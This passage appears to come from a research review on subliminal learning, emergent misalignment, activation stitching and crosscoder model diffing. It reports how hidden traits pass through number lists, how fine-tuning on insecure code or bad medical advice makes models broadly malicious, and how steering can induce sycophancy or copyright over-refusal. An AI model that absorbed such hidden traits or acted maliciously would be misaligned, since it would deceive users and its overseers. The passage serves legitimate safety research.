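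*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees only the direction of the first update. Later in training, the student may fit the visible outputs in ways that don't affect the hidden behaviour. In the digit experiments of *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, the student's gradient pointed in a helpful direction on 78% of steps, but the average cosine was only 0.0075. Learning therefore seems to depend on a very weak push that persists over many steps.

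### How strict the requirement is in language models

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested which parts of a shared history matter. The experiments used small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families, which come in versions with different starting weights, data order or training text. The researchers counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did. The last column shows how far these students exceeded their matched controls, in percentage points.

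| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
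| OLMo, different starting weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer occurred in every row more often than chance would explain, so a common ancestor isn't strictly necessary. But transfer was much weaker between different models, even those with the same starting weights, so the ancestor that matters most is the finished base model, not the random weights it started from. In Pythia, the strongest transfers between different models often required so much training that the student became worse at modelling ordinary text.

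Some of the weak transfer may occur because unrelated models that learned from similar text associate some of the same numbers with the same animal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies the teacher used. These lists preserved 40 to 92% of the same-model transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo, so part of the signal is just how often the teacher uses each number.

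When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, those with the same base as the teacher had no consistent advantage. However, these probabilities include animal names, so the signal is less hidden. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, removing the animal names left almost no transfer from the 160M Pythia model to the 410M one.

### The trait and its side effects

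Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why the base model matters so much. They found that an instruction to love an animal acts roughly like a steering vector in the teacher, and that the student learns a similar vector. When they reset the student's activations along this vector to the original model's values, more than half of the trait disappeared. The vector makes the model talk about the animal, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. This second effect depends on how that particular model happens to use its activation space.

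In tests with Qwen and OLMo, a model's own vector for a trait usually made its own biased number lists easier to predict, while OLMo's vectors made Qwen's lists harder to predict. So two models may both be able to represent a love of owls but be unable to pass it to each other through numbers. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding noise to the weights strengthened the effect, which tentatively supports this.

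The failure of subliminal learning between model families is therefore only weak evidence that the families store a trait differently. It is like applying one model's refusal direction to another model without first mapping between their activation spaces. A trained stitching layer might still transfer the vector for owl preference from one family to another.

### Emergent misalignment

Narrow training can also have broad effects, as when fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. This effect is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found it under various training conditions, including reinforcement learning.

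Sharma and Trivedi used cross-checkpoint stitching to reverse misalignment in a version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that others had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They asked 56 open-ended questions on general topics and 58 medical ones. A language model judged whether the general answers were misaligned and scored the medical advice from 0 to 100.

| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Misaligned general answers | Medical advice score |
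|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, clean activations at layer 19 | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| Fine-tuned, clean activations at layer 20 | 5.0% | 58.3 |
| Clean model | – | 81.9 |

Without a stitch, 35.6% of the fine-tuned model's general answers were misaligned. A stitch at layer 20 removed most of this misalignment, but the medical advice was still much worse than the clean model's. The bad advice represents a narrow skill that a developer might want to keep while removing side effects.

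The separation appears at only a few layers, though. In the 14B model, only layer 20 met the criteria for it, and deeper stitches restored good medical advice as well. In a 7B model, layers 8 to 11 met them. The broad and narrow effects therefore seem to depend on mostly the same layers. Disturbing the activations is not enough to remove misalignment, since noise of the same size as the clean stitch's change left it at 23 to 39% in the 7B model, close to the original 35%.

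### Behaviour attached to the chat format

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The piggyback hypothesis of generalization* how training on medical questions can affect answers about anything else. Sharma and Trivedi report that Zhao and Wu's team traced the misalignment to the chat-template tokens that precede every question, and restored aligned answers by replacing those tokens' representations with the original model's. Since the same tokens precede questions about headaches and politics, a behaviour attached to them would appear in answers to both.

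Sharma and Trivedi's results fit this idea. Replacing only the activations for the prompt had not stopped Llama-2 from refusing, but it kept misalignment at 0 to 4% for stitches at layers 10 to 18 of the 7B model. Misalignment returned with deeper stitches, probably because the response could already use what the fine-tuned early layers had computed from the prompt.

Subliminal learning can depend on the format too. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, trained students with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by telling the model that it is Qwen. One student that had learned to prefer wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with this prompt but in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. For two other animals, switching on the adapter only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. (The paper's title now looks too strong,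 since Tang and colleagues got subliminal learning with full fine-tuning.)

Model families use different chat formats. If a trait depends on Qwen's template tokens, a map from Qwen to Llama could fail to transfer it because Llama has no exact counterparts for those tokens, even if both models represent the trait similarly.

### Do separately trained models become misaligned in the same way?

If emergent misalignment is the easiest way to fit harmful training data, separately trained models might converge on it. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) supports this. It identifies one linear representation of general misalignment and another that confines bad behaviour to the training topic. Learning the narrow one required an extra penalty on changes outside that topic. The general one fitted the training data better and was more robust to disturbance.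 It also had more influence on predictions of pretraining text, which suggests that it builds on something the base model already had.

Other work also links misalignment to existing features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found several sparse autoencoder features that weakened during training on bad advice and made the models aligned again when strengthened. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (2026) found that in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS models, features linked to misalignment-inducing data lie unusually close to features for harmful behaviour. Removing the training examples closest to the harmful features reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

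These results make convergence plausible for copies of the same base model. Across model families, they show a similar arrangement within each model, which is weaker evidence than finding a single direction that can be mapped from one model to another. A direct test would use a learned map to transfer one model's misalignment direction into another model.

### Crosscoders and what chat training adds

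A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary trained on two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, used one to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at a middle layer. For input x, it approximates the two activations as

base(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·bⱼ  and  chat(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·cⱼ

plus a constant for each model. Feature j has the same strength fⱼ in both models, but its own direction in each, bⱼ and cⱼ. If bⱼ has almost no length, the feature appears to be specific to the chat model. Researchers measure this with

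½ · (1 + (‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖))

A score near 0.5 means that the feature is shared. Minder and colleagues call features with scores above 0.9 chat-only.

Early crosscoders kept the dictionary sparse with a penalty proportional to fⱼ(‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖), which made many shared features look chat-only. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true length is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model. Its true score is 0.85. For each true length a, the crosscoder picks the length l that minimises

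(a − l)² + λl

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best choice is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat direction gets length 0.7 and the base direction gets length 0, so the score rises to 1 although the base model has the feature.

The penalty is also the same whether a shared feature is described by one entry or by two, one for each model. Minder and colleagues checked for both problems by testing how well each chat-only direction could account for the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features in the older kind of crosscoder failed this test. They then trained a crosscoder that keeps only a fixed number of the most active features in each batch, which removes the incentive to shorten directions and discourages duplicate entries. Most of the chat-only features in this crosscoder passed the test.

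Several of these features concern refusal. One responded to requests for harmful instructions. Another responded to stereotypes about groups of people but not at all to a request for bomb-making instructions. Others responded to false statements by the user or to questions about the model's feelings. Refusal training in this model apparently added several signals with different triggers, which fits the evidence that more than one mechanism can produce refusal on its own.

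The researchers also ran a form of stitching in which they added chat-only features to the base model's activations and passed the result to the chat model's later layers. They then compared the predictions with those of the intact chat model. For the first nine response tokens they scored, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50% of the gap, compared with 6% for the other half. Over whole responses, the full dictionary closed only 59%, so the crosscoder missed much of what chat training changed.

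About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens. Using the chat model's activations on those tokens alone worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features on every token. This again suggests that much of the chat model's behaviour depends on the chat format.

A feature for harmful requests can be chat-only even though base models can already recognise harm, if the feature connects that recognition to a refusal. Minder and colleagues also note that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs.

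### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied the method to unrelated models in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. They reserved part of the dictionary for each model, because an ordinary crosscoder favours features that help reconstruct both. In a simulation where the true features were known, the crosscoder with this change recovered more of the model-specific features but also produced more false positives.

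They first checked whether the shared features aligned the two models. They took a steering vector for sycophancy from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rebuilt it from the shared features and applied it to Qwen3-8B, which behaved much like the steered Llama model. This is evidence that independently trained models can share the features behind a broad trait, although they compared examples, which are less informative than a measured rate of sycophancy.

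To test whether a feature was specific to one model, the researchers used a linear stitch to map its direction into the other model, then steered both models. A language model rated how similar the effects were, and the least similar pairs got an exclusivity score of 5. A feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama both scored 5.

A comparison of GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B found a feature, which also scored 5, that controls whether GPT-OSS-20B refuses to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening it made the model refuse even a sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Weakening it stopped the refusals, but the model mostly invented text instead of reciting the original.

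A feature that scores 5 is not necessarily unique, because the stitch may have lost it, as some maps lost refusal directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the features their method marks as exclusive don't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and that some of the political features did not appear in every training run. They also distinguish representations from concepts, since Llama may have the concept of Communist Party alignment without a matching direction that controls its answers.

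The copyright feature is an easy case because the DeepSeek model doesn't refuse such requests. It shows that one developer's training can add a refusal feature that another model lacks, but it doesn't show that two models that both refuse a harmful request use different features to do so.
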